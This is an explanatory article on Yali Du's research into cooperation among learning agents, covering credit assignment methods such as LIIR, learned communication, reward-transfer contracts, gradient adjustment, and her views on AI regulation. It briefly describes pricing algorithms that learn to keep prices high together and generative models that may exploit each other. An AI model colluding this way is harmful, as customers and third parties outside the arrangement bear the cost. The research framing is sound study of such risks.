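# Yali Du's research on cooperation between AI agents and alignment with human values

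## Who Yali Du is and what problem she studies

Yali Du is a computer scientist who studies how AI systems can learn to cooperate with one another and with people. Her King's College London staff profile lists her as Senior Lecturer in Artificial Intelligence and Head of the Distributed AI Research Group. She also leads the university's Cooperative AI Lab, whose stated aim is to enable machines "to exhibit cooperative and safe behavior". Its members work on cooperation among AI agents, coordination between AI and people, and "scalable alignment", which includes human value learning, safety and ethics.

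Du earned her doctorate at the University of Technology Sydney and held a postdoctoral fellowship at University College London before joining King's, according to her author profile at The Conversation. The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, appointed her a Turing Fellow in March 2024, according to the Cooperative AI Lab's *News* page.

In *Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning in a Complex World*, Du (2023) argues that her subject matters because of a change in how machines learn. Machine learning had its early successes with fixed datasets that included both the inputs and the right answers. Systems now learn increasingly from feedback on their actions. Those actions affect others who are also making decisions, so a designer who set out to build a single system ends up with a multi-agent problem.

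### Learning when others are learning too

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error. The agent is a program that observes its surroundings, chooses actions and receives rewards, which are numbers. Its policy is the rule that turns what it observes into an action, and training adjusts this rule to make the expected total reward over time as large as possible. Later rewards are usually discounted, so the total is r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where γ lies between 0 and 1. If γ is 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third as much as the same reward received immediately.

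Mathematicians have proved that some learning rules of this kind find the best policy for a single agent in a small enough world. The proofs assume that the world's rules stay the same. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents learn in the same environment, and what happens next depends on what all of them do. Suppose a warehouse robot has learned that the left aisle is always clear, because the other robot goes right. Then the other robot discovers that left is quicker. What the first robot learned is now wrong, even though nothing in the building has changed. Researchers call this non-stationarity, and Du, Leibo and colleagues (2023), in *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Learning*, treat it as a difficulty for every kind of multi-agent learning. Adding agents makes the problem harder because it increases the number of possible joint actions. Five agents with ten actions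 each have 100,000, and each further agent multiplies that by ten.

Another difficulty arises when the agents receive a team reward, a single score for all of them. If one agent does something useful while another gets in the way, both receive the same score. Working out whose action earned it is called credit assignment. An agent that cannot tell its own contribution from its teammates' may learn to do nothing, since it receives the reward anyway. This is called the lazy agent problem.

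The usual compromise is centralised training with decentralised execution. During training, a critic estimates how good a situation is. It receives every agent's observations and actions, while each agent's policy uses only that agent's own observations. After training, the agents no longer need the critic and can act without a central controller. The extra information helps the critic account for what the other agents are doing, which would appear to an agent learning on its own as unexplained changes in the world. Du and colleagues note that the critic's output is itself a learned estimate, which may limit how far the approach scales.

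### The 2023 review

Du wrote the review with Usman Islam and Richard Willis at King's and Joel Leibo and Peter Sunehag at Google DeepMind. It followed two tutorials on the same subject that she and Leibo gave together in December 2022 and February 2023. The five divide cooperative learning into team settings, where every agent receives the same reward, and mixed-motive settings, where each agent has its own reward and the agents' interests partly coincide and partly conflict.

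They explain the difference with football. Players who only want their team to win will pass whenever a pass makes a goal more likely. If each player is instead paid for the goals he scores himself, the game becomes mixed-motive. His interests still roughly match the team's, but he may shoot when he should pass. If the opposing manager then offers a much larger sum to the first player who scores an own goal, what is best for each player is bad for the team. This is a social dilemma, in which each agent can gain by acting selfishly but all do better if all cooperate. A social dilemma can arise from greed, when an agent does best by exploiting cooperators, or from fear, when an agent would rather see everyone act selfishly than be the only one who cooperates.

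Most of the review's methods for teams address credit assignment. One of them, COMA, uses a counterfactual to calculate each agent's credit. It takes the critic's value for what the team just did and subtracts the average value of what that agent might have done instead, with the other agents' actions held fixed. Another approach estimates the value of each agent's actions separately and combines these estimates into one for the team, while requiring that the team's best joint action consist of each agent's own best action. Value decomposition networks add the individual estimates. QMIX allows any combination in which raising one agent's estimate never lowers the team's.

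That choice matters when, for example, a door opens only if two agents push together. If pushing alone is worth nothing, the agents' individual values add up to zero, so a sum cannot represent the value of pushing together, but QMIX can. If pushing alone also carries a penalty, QMIX fails too, because whether an agent should push then depends on what its partner does. More flexible methods exist. Other methods work on the reward directly, such as Du's LIIR (2019), which learns an additional reward for each agent. Other researchers let the agents send each other messages. When the review appeared, rewards that arrive only at the end of an episode were still poorly understood, and attempts to split them up had worked only at small scale.

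Assigning credit is easier in mixed-motive settings, since each agent has its own reward to learn from. But agents that each pursue their own reward often settle into behaviour that is bad for all of them. A common test is the game Clean Up, where agents earn reward by picking apples, which grow only while the river is clean enough. Cleaning takes time away from picking, so each agent does better if the others clean. If they all leave it to the others, the apples stop growing.

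Du and colleagues sort the remedies by mechanism. Some add a term for other agents' rewards to each agent's own. Inequity aversion, for example, subtracts an envy penalty when others are ahead and a guilt penalty when the agent itself is ahead. Its designers found that the best balance between the two differed from one dilemma to the next, so someone has to tune it. Plain altruism of this sort also does not depend on how the other agents behave, so they can exploit it.

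Other methods keep the agents self-interested but have them consider how they affect their partners. For example, an agent may cooperate only with partners who cooperate. LOLA goes further by having an agent predict its partner's next learning step and choose a policy suited to the partner after that step. This can teach the partner that cooperating brings more reward. The original version of LOLA assumes that the partner is a simple learner that doesn't make such predictions.

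Reputation can also lead agents to cooperate. In one study that the review covers, people playing Clean Up cooperated when the others could identify them but not when they were anonymous. Artificial agents with a built-in dislike of contributing more or less than the group average showed the same pattern. Finally, agents can use contracts to bind themselves to joint actions or payments. For example, an apple-picker can pay another agent to clean the river. The reward transfers that Willis and Du study are a kind of contract. Contracts don't require goodwill, but they need some way to make agents keep to them.

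It is hard to say which of these works best. For a team, the obvious measure is the team reward. When agents have mixed motives, most researchers report social welfare, the sum of all agents' rewards, but in Clean Up that sum can be high while one agent cleans the river all day and eats nothing. The review therefore also discusses measures of equality and the welfare of the worst-off agent. The review found little consensus on how to measure cooperativeness itself, with many papers using measures that fit only their own task or mechanism. In games that unfold over time, such as Clean Up, agents also have to learn how to cooperate, so a poor result may come from selfishness or from incompetence.

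The open problems they list follow from this. Most mixed-motive tests used simple grid worlds, and they wanted realistic ones, such as driving and warehouse robotics, along with measures that carry over between tasks. They also wanted more work on cooperation with strangers, distinguishing a visitor who has to learn an unfamiliar group's conventions from a resident majority that has to keep maintaining public goods when newcomers arrive. They thought large language models were promising as agents in such studies, though nobody yet knew how promising. Du's group has since worked on several of these problems. In March 2025 it released SocialJax, a fast suite of social dilemma environments built with Leibo, and later that year it had a paper accepted on how well language-model agents generalise.

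### Her public statements on risk and regulation

Du's fullest statement on regulation dates from late 2023, after OpenAI had dismissed and then rehired its chief executive, Sam Altman. According to King's College London's *News tracker* (2024), she collaborated on *Turmoil at OpenAI shows we must address whether AI developers can regulate*, an article for general readers in The Conversation. It covers the dangers of biased training data, leaks of private information, and attacks that trick a language model into doing something it should not, but does not mention loss of human control over AI.

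The article casts doubt on self-regulation by companies whose senior staff disagree about how to develop AI, and it calls for stronger and broader rules. It also explains why outside regulators struggle: research turns into products quickly, and few people have the skills or computing power to check the models. It suggests that oversight of early research and training may catch some harms at their source, and that standards for when a system is "safe enough" could be stricter in areas such as criminal justice and hiring. It doesn't say how to set such a standard, beyond suggesting that developers, regulators and a varied sample of the public should work on it together.

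Her later work addresses part of that question. In 2025 the AI Security Institute, a British government body, chose her project on the cooperative behaviour of generative AI systems as one of 20 from more than 300 applications. The grants are worth up to £200,000 each, according to the institute's *20 Systemic Safety Grant Awardees Announced*. Du planned to let common generative models already on the market interact and see whether they cooperated or exploited each other, as a step towards a safety benchmark. Without a robust understanding of such interactions, she said in King's College London's *King's scientists receive government funding to enable smooth transition* (2025), "deployment could potentially be dangerous". The article gives the example of two driverless cars turning into the same road from opposite sides. If both are too accommodating, each waits for the other and traffic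 stops, but if both prioritise only getting their own passenger there fast, they crash. More cooperativeness is therefore not always safer, and Du wants data on how likely each outcome is.

*Artificial intelligence* (Gajjar, 2023), an explainer for the UK Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology (POST), mentions potential existential risks among many other topics. The Cooperative AI Lab says Du sat on POST's board for AI, but the briefing lists her as an external reviewer, separately from the board. POST's *Editorial policy* states that briefings may not reflect reviewers' opinions, so reviewing this one does not show that Du shares its account of the risks.

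### Two meanings of "alignment"

In Du's work, the word "alignment" has two meanings. Objective alignment means that what is good for one agent agrees with what is good for the group. *Aligning Individual and Collective Objectives in Multi-Agent Cooperation* (Li and Zhang, 2024), which King's lists among Du's publications, uses the word in this sense to describe adjusting the learning process to bring individual and collective goals together. Value alignment means that an AI system's behaviour agrees with what people want or judge right.

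Neither cooperation between agents nor alignment with human values guarantees the other. If several shops let learning programs set their prices, the programs may discover that they all earn more by keeping prices high. Each program's interest then matches the group's, but customers pay more. Conversely, a driverless car that minimizes only its passenger's journey time may be doing just what that passenger asked, but two such cars can still collide.

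Du's talks join the two ideas. In her abstract for a February 2024 lecture, MBZUAI's *Learning to Cooperate in Multi-Agent Systems* (2024), she describes an "agent alignment problem" of building agents that act in harmony with their users' intentions and adapt as circumstances change. She adds that developers must consider the norms and values of the groups affected. The problem is worse with many learners, she says, because when feedback is limited they can settle into an equilibrium (a pattern that no agent gains by leaving on its own) that differs from what people expected. Her abstract for a March 2025 seminar, published by UCL ELLIS (2025), again pairs user intentions with broader societal considerations. Neither abstract explains what an agent should do in the harder case for value alignment, when its user wants something that the group's norms forbid.

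When agents share one reward, their objectives are already aligned, because whatever raises one agent's reward raises everyone's. The remaining problem is how each agent can find out what it contributed to that reward.

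## Agents that share one reward: individual rewards and learned communication

Two agents stand on a number line, one at 8 and the other at 0, and both need to reach −5. At each step an agent can add one to its position, subtract one or stay put. The team reward depends only on the sum of their distances to the target, and it grows as that sum shrinks. The distances start at 13 and 5, which add up to 18. If the first agent moves the right way, to 7, and the second moves the wrong way, to 1, the distances become 12 and 6. If the first moves the wrong way, to 9, and the second moves the right way, to −1, they become 14 and 4. The sum is still 18 in both cases, so neither agent can tell from the team reward which of them made the mistake.

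The agents could still work it out over many attempts. If each picks a direction at random, the new sum averages 17 when the first agent moved the right way and 19 when it didn't. This gets harder as the team grows, because with ten agents, the random moves of the other nine typically shift the sum about three times as much as one agent's own move does.

### How LIIR gives each agent its own reward

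Du, Han and colleagues (2019) tackled this problem in *LIIR* ("learning individual intrinsic reward") by having each agent learn from an intrinsic reward as well as the team reward. An intrinsic reward comes from the learning algorithm rather than the environment. Researchers often write such extra rewards by hand, for example a small bonus for damaging an enemy, but agents may then chase the bonus and neglect the task. In LIIR, a neural network computes the intrinsic reward from an agent's situation and action, and is trained along with the agents' policies. Du wrote the paper with Lei Han, Meng Fang, Ji Liu, Tianhong Dai and Dacheng Tao.

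Write r for the team reward and bᵢ for the intrinsic reward of agent i. The agent learns from a proxy reward that combines them:

pᵢ = r + λbᵢ

The constant λ sets how much the intrinsic reward counts. Du and her co-authors set it to 0.01, as an earlier single-agent method had done, and found that other values made little difference.

Training then alternates between two steps. In the inner step, each agent improves its policy on its own proxy reward. If θᵢ stands for the adjustable numbers in agent i's policy, the update is

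θᵢ′ = θᵢ + α Aᵢ ∇log πᵢ(aᵢ)

Here πᵢ(aᵢ) is the probability of the agent choosing action aᵢ, and changing θᵢ in the direction of the gradient ∇log πᵢ(aᵢ) makes that action more likely. The advantage Aᵢ is how much more proxy reward the action brought than the agent's critic predicted. The learning rate α sets the step size. The update makes an action more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

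In the outer step, the algorithm changes the intrinsic rewards so that the updated policies earn more team reward. Let J be the expected total team reward and η the adjustable numbers in the intrinsic reward network. J contains no intrinsic reward, so η can affect it only by changing what the agents learn. The chain rule from calculus turns this into a gradient:

∂J/∂η = Σᵢ (∂J/∂θᵢ′) · (∂θᵢ′/∂η)

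The factor ∂J/∂θᵢ′ measures how a small change in agent i's updated policy affects the team reward. A central critic helps estimate it. The factor ∂θᵢ′/∂η measures how a change in the agent's intrinsic reward would have changed what it learned. Since the advantage Aᵢ includes λbᵢ, this factor is roughly αλ ∇log πᵢ(aᵢ) · ∂bᵢ/∂η for a single action.

Multiplying the factors gives a simple rule, at least when the policy changes only a little at each update. The intrinsic reward for an action in a given situation goes up if the team then does better than the central critic predicted, and down if it does worse. In the number-line game, steps towards −5 precede good team results more often than steps away do, so they gradually earn a higher intrinsic reward. When one agent later steps towards −5 and the other steps away, leaving the sum at 18, their proxy rewards will differ.

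LIIR adds a place to store averages from earlier episodes, so that they can inform each agent's reward at each step. It has no extra source of information about who contributed what, and an ordinary algorithm with a central critic could, in principle, extract the same averages from the same episodes.

The outer step is also why Du and colleagues describe LIIR's objective as consistent with the original problem. If an intrinsic reward leads an agent away from what helps the team, the team reward falls and the outer step adjusts the intrinsic reward to counter this. Mathematicians have proved that one class of hand-written bonuses, called potential-based shaping, leaves the best policy unchanged, but LIIR has no comparable proof. Its agents optimise the proxy reward, and the outer step accounts for only one policy update ahead, using an estimated gradient. A misleading intrinsic reward could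 persist for some time, though a small λ limits the damage.

### The StarCraft tests and the reviewers' doubts

The main tests were small battles in the video game StarCraft II. A separate learning agent controls each unit on one side, and the game's built-in AI controls the opposing army. Each side has three marines on the map 3M and eight on 8M. On 2S3Z, each side has two Stalkers, which shoot from a distance, and three Zealots, which fight at close range. On 3S5Z, each side has three Stalkers and five Zealots.

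Du and her co-authors compared LIIR with QMIX, COMA, agents that learn independently and agents that share a plain central critic, measuring the share of test battles won as training went on. LIIR did better overall than the existing methods, and the meta-review from NeurIPS (2019), a machine-learning conference, cites this result as a reason for accepting the paper.

All three reviewers thought the method had limited novelty, and two called it a straightforward extension or application of existing work, according to the reviews published by NeurIPS (2019). That work was LIRPG, a 2018 method by Zheng and colleagues that learns an intrinsic reward for a single agent. As *Learning Intrinsic Rewards as a Bi-Level Optimization Problem* explains, LIRPG already used the chain rule to train an intrinsic reward on the agent's overall reward.

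Du and her co-authors conceded that LIRPG had inspired the technical part, but replied that with several agents it is not obvious how an individual's intrinsic reward connects to the team's total reward, and that their two-level formulation supplies this connection. This seems a fair description of a modest advance. The two-level formulation was perhaps less obvious than the reviewers thought, since *Learning Intrinsic Rewards as a Bi-Level Optimization Problem*, which appeared a year after LIIR, presents the same view of the single-agent problem as its key insight.

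The reviewers also wanted more tests. One asked why the StarCraft maps differed from those in the COMA paper, and Du's team answered that 8M, 2S3Z and 3S5Z were harder than the maps they had left out. To show that LIIR worked outside StarCraft, they added 1D Pursuit, the number-line game. They plotted the intrinsic rewards from 100 episodes, separating steps towards the target from steps away from it, and reported that LIIR had learned to reward both agents sensibly. The right move is obvious in this game, which is rarely true in a StarCraft battle. But the game has only two agents and three actions, so the result is weak evidence that LIIR would do the same in larger teams.

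LIIR is meant to produce diverse behaviour by giving the agents different rewards, but one reviewer noticed that many of the learned reward curves overlapped. Du and her co-authors replied that most of the agents see similar things, so their intrinsic rewards are similar too. That is plausible for three marines fighting side by side. If it is right, the overlap doesn't show that the method failed, but it isn't evidence of diversity either.

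To further check whether the intrinsic rewards made sense, they looked at units with less than half their health left. A weakened unit usually does better to retreat, so its intrinsic reward for attacking should be low. Over 100 test battles, the cosine similarity between units' health and their intrinsic reward for attacking, which can range from −1 to 1, averaged 0.55 on 2S3Z and 0.67 on 3M.

These numbers are weaker evidence than they seem because cosine similarity, unlike correlation, doesn't subtract the average from each set of numbers before comparing them. Health is never negative, so if the intrinsic rewards were also mostly positive, the similarity would be high even if the two were unrelated. For example, two unrelated sets of numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1 have a cosine similarity of about 0.75. The result supports the claim only if the intrinsic rewards were often negative.

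One reviewer complained that missing settings would make the work hard to reproduce. The reply included several of them, such as the learning rates (0.0005) and the batch size (32). Du also released the code in *Learning Individual Intrinsic Reward in MARL*, which allowed other groups to run LIIR, and they got less favorable results.

### What later methods changed

*AIIR-MIX* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2023), a method from Southeast University in China, keeps the idea of learning an intrinsic reward that raises the team reward. Its network computes this reward by comparing each agent's situation and last action with those of its teammates, using an attention mechanism that gives more weight to the most similar teammates. A small additional network replaces the fixed λ. It takes the team reward as input and determines how to combine it with the intrinsic rewards, so in effect λ varies with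 how well the team is doing. Li, Liu and colleagues call the combination non-linear, although by their formula it is still a multiple of the intrinsic reward plus a constant for any fixed team reward.

Li and colleagues tested AIIR-MIX on 8M, 2S3Z, 3S5Z and MMM, a map that mixes marines, heavier infantry and a healing aircraft. They trained each method five times and plotted the average win rates. AIIR-MIX beat LIIR, QMIX and the other baselines on all four maps. On 8M, agents trained with only one of the two changes learned more slowly than with LIIR, and only the combination beat LIIR.

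In their tests, LIIR itself did well on 8M, where all the units are alike, but learned slowly and performed poorly on the three mixed maps. This is more surprising, because Du and her co-authors had suggested that LIIR could do much better on the mixed map 3S5Z, where agents might need to act in more varied ways. Neither comparison is conclusive, because each team was testing its own method against baselines, and results in this field can depend heavily on tuning and implementation details.

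Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025) moved further from LIIR in *Learning Individual Intrinsic Reward in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Incorporating Generalized Human Expertise*. Their method, LIGHT, rewards agents for following rules of thumb. In one StarCraft example, a unit should move if its health is below 15 or if it can't attack. The rule gives a probability for each action, and the agent's intrinsic reward falls as its own preferences move away from these probabilities. The rules represent human knowledge only indirectly, because Wu and colleagues extract them from recorded data on learning agents and then select the ones that agree with human knowledge.

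LIGHT has no outer step to check whether the intrinsic reward helps the team, so agents earn intrinsic reward for following a rule even if the rule is bad. But LIGHT can guide agents before they have earned any team reward. LIIR does this poorly because its outer step learns from differences in the team reward, and there is little to learn from when that reward is almost always zero.

The test results fit this explanation. When StarCraft agents received frequent rewards, most methods won nearly every battle on three of the four maps, and only LIIR failed on the fourth, where two marines face a single stronger enemy. Wu and colleagues then restricted the rewards to victories and to the deaths of units on either side. LIGHT did best on every map, while LIIR fell behind MASER, another method based on individual intrinsic rewards. LIIR also did poorly in a foraging game in which agents must work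 together to collect food that one agent can't collect alone. Wu and colleagues attribute this to a failure to explore cooperative strategies.

LIGHT's gains over QMIX varied by map. On a map with four marines a side, its agents finished battles in 21.64 steps on average, compared with 25.05 for QMIX, but on the two-marine map they took 34.38 steps, compared with 34.91. Performance dropped when Wu and colleagues replaced the rules with random preferences, so the content of the rules mattered.

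On many of the StarCraft maps used to test these methods, agents can win a fair number of battles by following a script that depends only on the time elapsed, not on what they see. A high win rate is therefore weak evidence that agents have learned to respond to one another.

### Learning whom to message and what to send

Even with better credit assignment, an agent can't see what is happening outside its view. For example, a robot may not know that a teammate around the corner has already reached the goal they both saw. Sending messages can fix this, but if every agent sends everything to every other agent, the number of messages grows roughly with the square of the team's size, and most will be useless to their recipients.

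Du, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Correlated Communication Topology in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, had the agents learn who should be connected to whom. The connections can change from moment to moment and are learned so as to increase the agents' rewards. "Correlated" means that the connections are chosen jointly. Suppose two robots are carrying a box and only one of them needs to send its position to the other. If each tosses its own coin to decide whether to send, then a quarter of the time neither does, and another quarter of the time both do. A joint choice can ensure that exactly one message is sent every time.

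They represented these joint choices with a normalizing flow, a sequence of reversible transformations that turns simple random numbers into samples from a more complicated distribution. Because the transformations are reversible, the algorithm can also calculate how probable a sample was, which it needs to make successful patterns of connection more likely. After centralised training, each agent acts on its own observations and the messages it receives. The method worked well in a navigation game, where agents have to spread out over several landmarks, and in controlling traffic lights.

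*Team-wise Effective Communication in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024), by Yang, Zhao and colleagues including Du, introduces TeamComm, a method in which agents form and re-form smaller teams as the situation changes. Messages within a team travel through a different channel from messages between teams, so an agent can share details with its closest partners without sending them to everyone. Agents also learn what to put in their messages, using the information bottleneck, a principle that rewards useful messages and penalises those that carry more about the sender's observations than they need to. TeamComm outperformed existing methods in seven scenarios across three environments, some cooperative and some competitive.

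Du's related paper *Goal-oriented Semantic Communication in Bandwidth-constrained MARL* concerns channels with limited capacity. Goal-oriented communication aims to send what helps the receiver do its task, whereas an ordinary radio link is designed to reproduce the transmitted bits exactly. A drone might therefore send "the left side is clear" instead of a photograph, and send nothing if its teammates could have guessed that.

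A shared reward makes all this easier, because an agent that misleads its teammates also lowers its own reward. When agents have separate rewards, a sender may gain from a false message, so receivers need a reason to believe the messages they get.

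## Agents whose interests conflict: reward transfer and gradient adjustment

When agents have separate rewards, an agent may know how to help the group and still do better by not helping. The Prisoner's Dilemma is the simplest case. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect. They get 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the cooperator gets 0. Whatever the other player does, a player gets 1 more by defecting, so two self-interested players end up with 1 each when they could have had 3.

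Du has worked on two ways to address conflicts of interest between agents: a contract that changes the rewards self-interested agents receive, and a training method that changes how agents learn from their rewards.

### Contracts to share future rewards

Willis, Du and colleagues (2023) propose reward transfer, in which players agree before the game starts to give each other fixed shares of whatever they earn. The table shows a player's final reward in the Prisoner's Dilemma if both players keep the same share of their own reward and give each other the rest.

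| The player's situation | No contract | Both keep 3/4 | Both keep 0.7 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cooperates with a cooperator | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Defects on a cooperator | 4 | 3 | 2.8 |
| Cooperates with a defector | 0 | 1 | 1.2 |
| Defects on a defector | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Defecting raises a player's own reward by 1 and lowers the partner's by 3. When both players keep a share s of their own reward and transfer the rest, a player who defects therefore gains s but loses 3(1 − s) in transfers from the partner. These amounts are equal when s is 3/4, so cooperating and defecting give the same reward. When both keep 0.7, cooperating is better whatever the partner does. Two cooperators end up with the same reward as they would without the contract, since their transfers to each other cancel out.

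The 3/4 is the game's symmetrical self-interest level. This is the largest share of their own reward that players can keep, if all keep the same share and split the rest equally among the others, with cooperation still each player's best choice whatever the others do. A low level means that individual and group interests conflict strongly. Every social dilemma has such a level, because Willis and colleagues define social dilemmas as games in which each act of cooperation raises the total reward. If each of n players keeps only 1/n of their own reward, everyone receives the average reward and so gains when the total rises.

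Splitting the rest equally can be wasteful, because some of it may go to players who have no effect on the player giving it away. The general self-interest level allows unequal splits. In a transfer matrix T, the entry tᵢⱼ is the fraction of player i's reward that goes to player j, and the diagonal entry tᵢᵢ is the share that player i keeps. After the transfers, player i has Σⱼ tⱼᵢrⱼ, where rⱼ is what player j earned in the game. The general self-interest level is the highest value that the smallest tᵢᵢ can take in a matrix that makes cooperation every player's best choice.

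A linear program, a standard method for finding the best solution under constraints, can calculate it. The program makes a number z as large as possible, subject to these conditions:

- every player keeps at least z;
- every entry lies between 0 and 1, and each row adds up to 1, so that no reward appears or disappears;
- for every player, and every combination of choices by the others, defecting pays no more than cooperating after the transfers.

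The last condition requires most of the computation. With n players there are n × 2ⁿ⁻¹ such comparisons, or 5,120 for ten players. In a test on a laptop, the solving time rose from 0.02 seconds for eight players to 86 seconds for 17, roughly tripling with each added player towards the end. With 30 players, the payoffs alone take about 30 billion numbers to write down.

Some games are structured enough to solve by hand, and they show how much the general level depends on who affects whom. Let c be the benefit that a cooperator gives to others and d what a player gains by defecting, with c = 3 and d = 1 as before. If n players each spread the benefit equally over the others, the general level is c/(c + d(n − 1)), which is 1/4 for ten players. If each player's cooperation benefits only one neighbour, the general level is c/(c + d), or 3/4, for any number of players, because each player needs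 to transfer reward only to the player who can help them. Splitting the transfers equally among all the other players in this second game would lower the level to 1/4 for ten players. If influence instead halves with each step around a circle, players can keep at least 3/7 of their reward, however large the group.

In a later summary in *Resolving Social Dilemmas with Minimal Reward Transfer*, Willis, Du and colleagues (2025) conclude that, in general, the self-interest level stays stable as a group grows if agents mostly affect their neighbours, but tends to zero if everyone affects everyone. Large groups therefore aren't necessarily harder to get to cooperate, although they warn that the best-connected agent may limit what is possible.

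### What a contract needs

The contract must be binding. Willis and colleagues leave open how to enforce it, but suggest legal contracts or smart contracts that pay out automatically. The players must also value the reward in the same currency and choose rationally.

Getting everyone to sign is hard because a player can gain by staying out while the others sign. Suppose that nine of the ten players in the everyone-affects-everyone game sign a contract, each keeping slightly less than 1/4. Cooperation is then the best choice for all nine, and each ends up with about 2.67, compared with 1 if everybody defected. But the tenth player gets 4 by staying out and defecting, which is more than the 3 from joining, so the players now face a dilemma over whether to sign. They can avoid this by agreeing that the contract takes effect only if all ten sign, provided that the holdout believes they will stick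 to that condition.

A player's beliefs can also keep it from signing a contract. In the game of Chicken, defecting is the best response to a cooperator but not to a defector. Willis and colleagues point out that a player who expects the other to cooperate without a contract can get 4 by defecting, so it has no reason to sign one that yields 3.

The general level also ignores fairness. They show this by tripling one player's rewards in the Prisoner's Dilemma, so that mutual cooperation gives the richer player 9 and the poorer one 3. (They also slightly reduce the richer player's reward for defecting alone, to keep the game a social dilemma.) The transfers that let both players keep the most leave them with 6 each, and the richer player could reasonably object to this equal split. They suggest adding a "lawyer", an imaginary player who collects whatever part of the transfers isn't needed as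 an incentive and shares it among those who cooperated. This could turn 6 and 6 into 8 and 4, but someone still has to decide which split is fair. *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games* (2026) later builds fairness into the goal itself. It derives a similar threshold for cooperation using proportional fairness, which adds up the logarithms of the rewards and so gives more weight to gains by those who have little.

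Finally, the sum excludes everyone outside the contract, and Willis and colleagues mention collusion between firms as a case where cooperation harms society.

### Estimating the level in games played over time

In a game like Clean Up, nobody can write down the payoff of every possible policy, so Willis, Du and colleagues (2025) estimate the symmetrical level by training agents in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*. They first train the agents without any reward sharing, starting with one agent and gradually adding the others. They then lower the share of reward that each agent keeps, step by step, as training continues. The estimate is the largest share at which the total reward is not statistically worse than the best they measured. The test is deliberately hard because the agents start with selfish habits, which the incentives must be strong enough to break.

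They tried this on three games, with five training runs each. In Commons Harvest, apples regrow more slowly when fewer are left nearby, and a patch picked bare never recovers. Groups of up to four agents showed restraint, but groups of five or more stripped the patches. With seven agents, total reward averaged 295 when each kept 33% of its reward and 540 when each kept 29%, so the level lies between 29% and 33%. An agent that keeps 29% still values an apple it picks itself about two and a half times as much as one picked by any other agent.

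For Clean Up, also with seven agents, the estimate was between 0.25 and 0.29. Before sharing, three agents in one recorded run cleaned the river at the start, left to pick apples and returned only when the apples ran out. After training with sharing, one of the three cleaned full-time, picked no apples and got its reward from its share of the others' apples.

The third game, Externality Mushrooms, turned out not to be a social dilemma. Its designers had meant red mushrooms to be the selfish choice and green ones the prosocial choice. But eating a mushroom makes more of that colour grow, so an agent that eats green ones benefits later when others eat them too. Agents that trained in the full group from the beginning ate red ones almost exclusively, which looked selfish, but they did so because they had failed to learn about this delayed benefit to themselves.

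This is useful to know about a benchmark, but it also shows a weakness of the measure, which depends on what a particular learning algorithm finds. In Commons Harvest, even the best groups of seven earned less in total than one agent alone, so all seven would have been better off if one skilled agent had done the picking and shared the reward while the others stayed out of the way. When Willis and colleagues started from agents that had never met others, the groups also learned to cooperate, though more slowly, while keeping somewhat more of their own rewards than the estimated level.

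Running such experiments takes a lot of computing time. *SocialJax* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2025), which Du, Willis and Leibo co-wrote, provides nine social dilemma environments that run in parallel on graphics processors. Training is at least 50 times faster than with the standard software for Melting Pot, the Google DeepMind suite from which most of the environments come. A billion steps of the simple game Coins take under three hours, compared with about 150 hours or more before. Each environment also has its own measure of cooperation, such as the number of river tiles cleaned. These scores need careful interpretation. In the Harvest games, for example, the measure is how many apples remain, so agents that never pick any get a high score.

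Guo and colleagues also tested how much reward sharing each game requires, measured by how much an agent values another's reward relative to its own, from 0 (selfish) to 1 (a team reward). In Clean Up, agents earned nothing at 0, about 1,780 at 0.5 and 970 at 1. A full team reward brings back the credit assignment problem, so some self-interest can help agents learn. In Gift Refinement, where agents must trust others with tokens that grow in value when given away, only a full team reward worked well.

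The open version of Commons Harvest also needed a full team reward to meet their criterion of 95% of the best result. In the earlier experiments, a weight of 0.4 had been enough. The maps, training procedures and criteria all differed, so a self-interest level estimated in one version of a game may not apply to another.

### Changing how agents learn

In both sets of experiments, the researchers imposed the sharing and the agents never negotiated it. A designer who controls all the agents can go further and change the learning rule itself. Li and Zhang, with Du and four others, did this in a method called Altruistic Gradient Adjustment, or AgA. It treats learning as reducing a loss, which here is simply reward with the sign reversed. A gradient is the direction in which a loss rises fastest, and training moves a policy's adjustable numbers the opposite way. AgA replaces the usual gradient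 with

ξ_c + λ(ξ + H_cᵀξ_c)

The first term, ξ_c, is the gradient of the collective loss, so following it improves the result for the group. The second, ξ, contains the gradient of each agent's own loss. The third multiplies ξ_c by H_c, a matrix that describes how the collective loss curves. This product gives the direction in which the collective gradient grows fastest, so stepping the other way leads towards a fixed point, where that gradient is zero and learning from it stops.

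But some fixed points are bad places to stop. A local minimum of the collective loss is a stable fixed point, because the policies return to it after a small push. A local maximum is unstable, and the group does badly there. The designer chooses the size of λ, and the algorithm sets its sign at each step from the three gradients. Usually λ is positive near a minimum, where the third term pulls the policies in, and negative near a maximum, where it pushes them away. The sign can be the opposite if the agents' own gradients strongly oppose the third term.

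Li and Zhang prove that this choice of sign turns the gradient in the right direction near fixed points. However, the proof covers only values of λ near zero, whereas the main experiments in the larger games set λ to 100. It also doesn't guarantee anything about the individual agents' rewards. When λ is negative, the second term changes sign too, so each agent steps against its own interest.

Their simplest test was a public goods game. Two players each have 1 to spend and choose how much to put into a pot, which grows by half and is then split equally. Each unit contributed leaves the contributor 0.25 worse off but the pair 0.5 better off, so the total is highest, at 3, when both contribute everything. Over 50 runs, AgA averaged 2.90, compared with 2.81 for optimising only the collective reward and 2.32 for agents that each optimised their own reward.

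The gap between 2.90 and 2.81 probably reflects how many steps each method needed. In this game more contribution always means more total reward, so an algorithm that follows only the collective reward will keep raising contributions, but each run stopped after at most 100 steps. AgA needed 1,389 steps in total, against 3,252 for the collective method. Each AgA step took longer, though, at 0.74 milliseconds against 0.28, so AgA was slightly slower overall.

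AgA's advantage was bigger in the larger games, but these had only three runs each. With five agents in Cleanup (another version of Clean Up), AgA reached a social welfare of about 105, about 56% more than the next best method. That method, also from Du's group, adds social welfare to each agent's own reward. In Harvest, AgA beat the runner-up by about 34 points.

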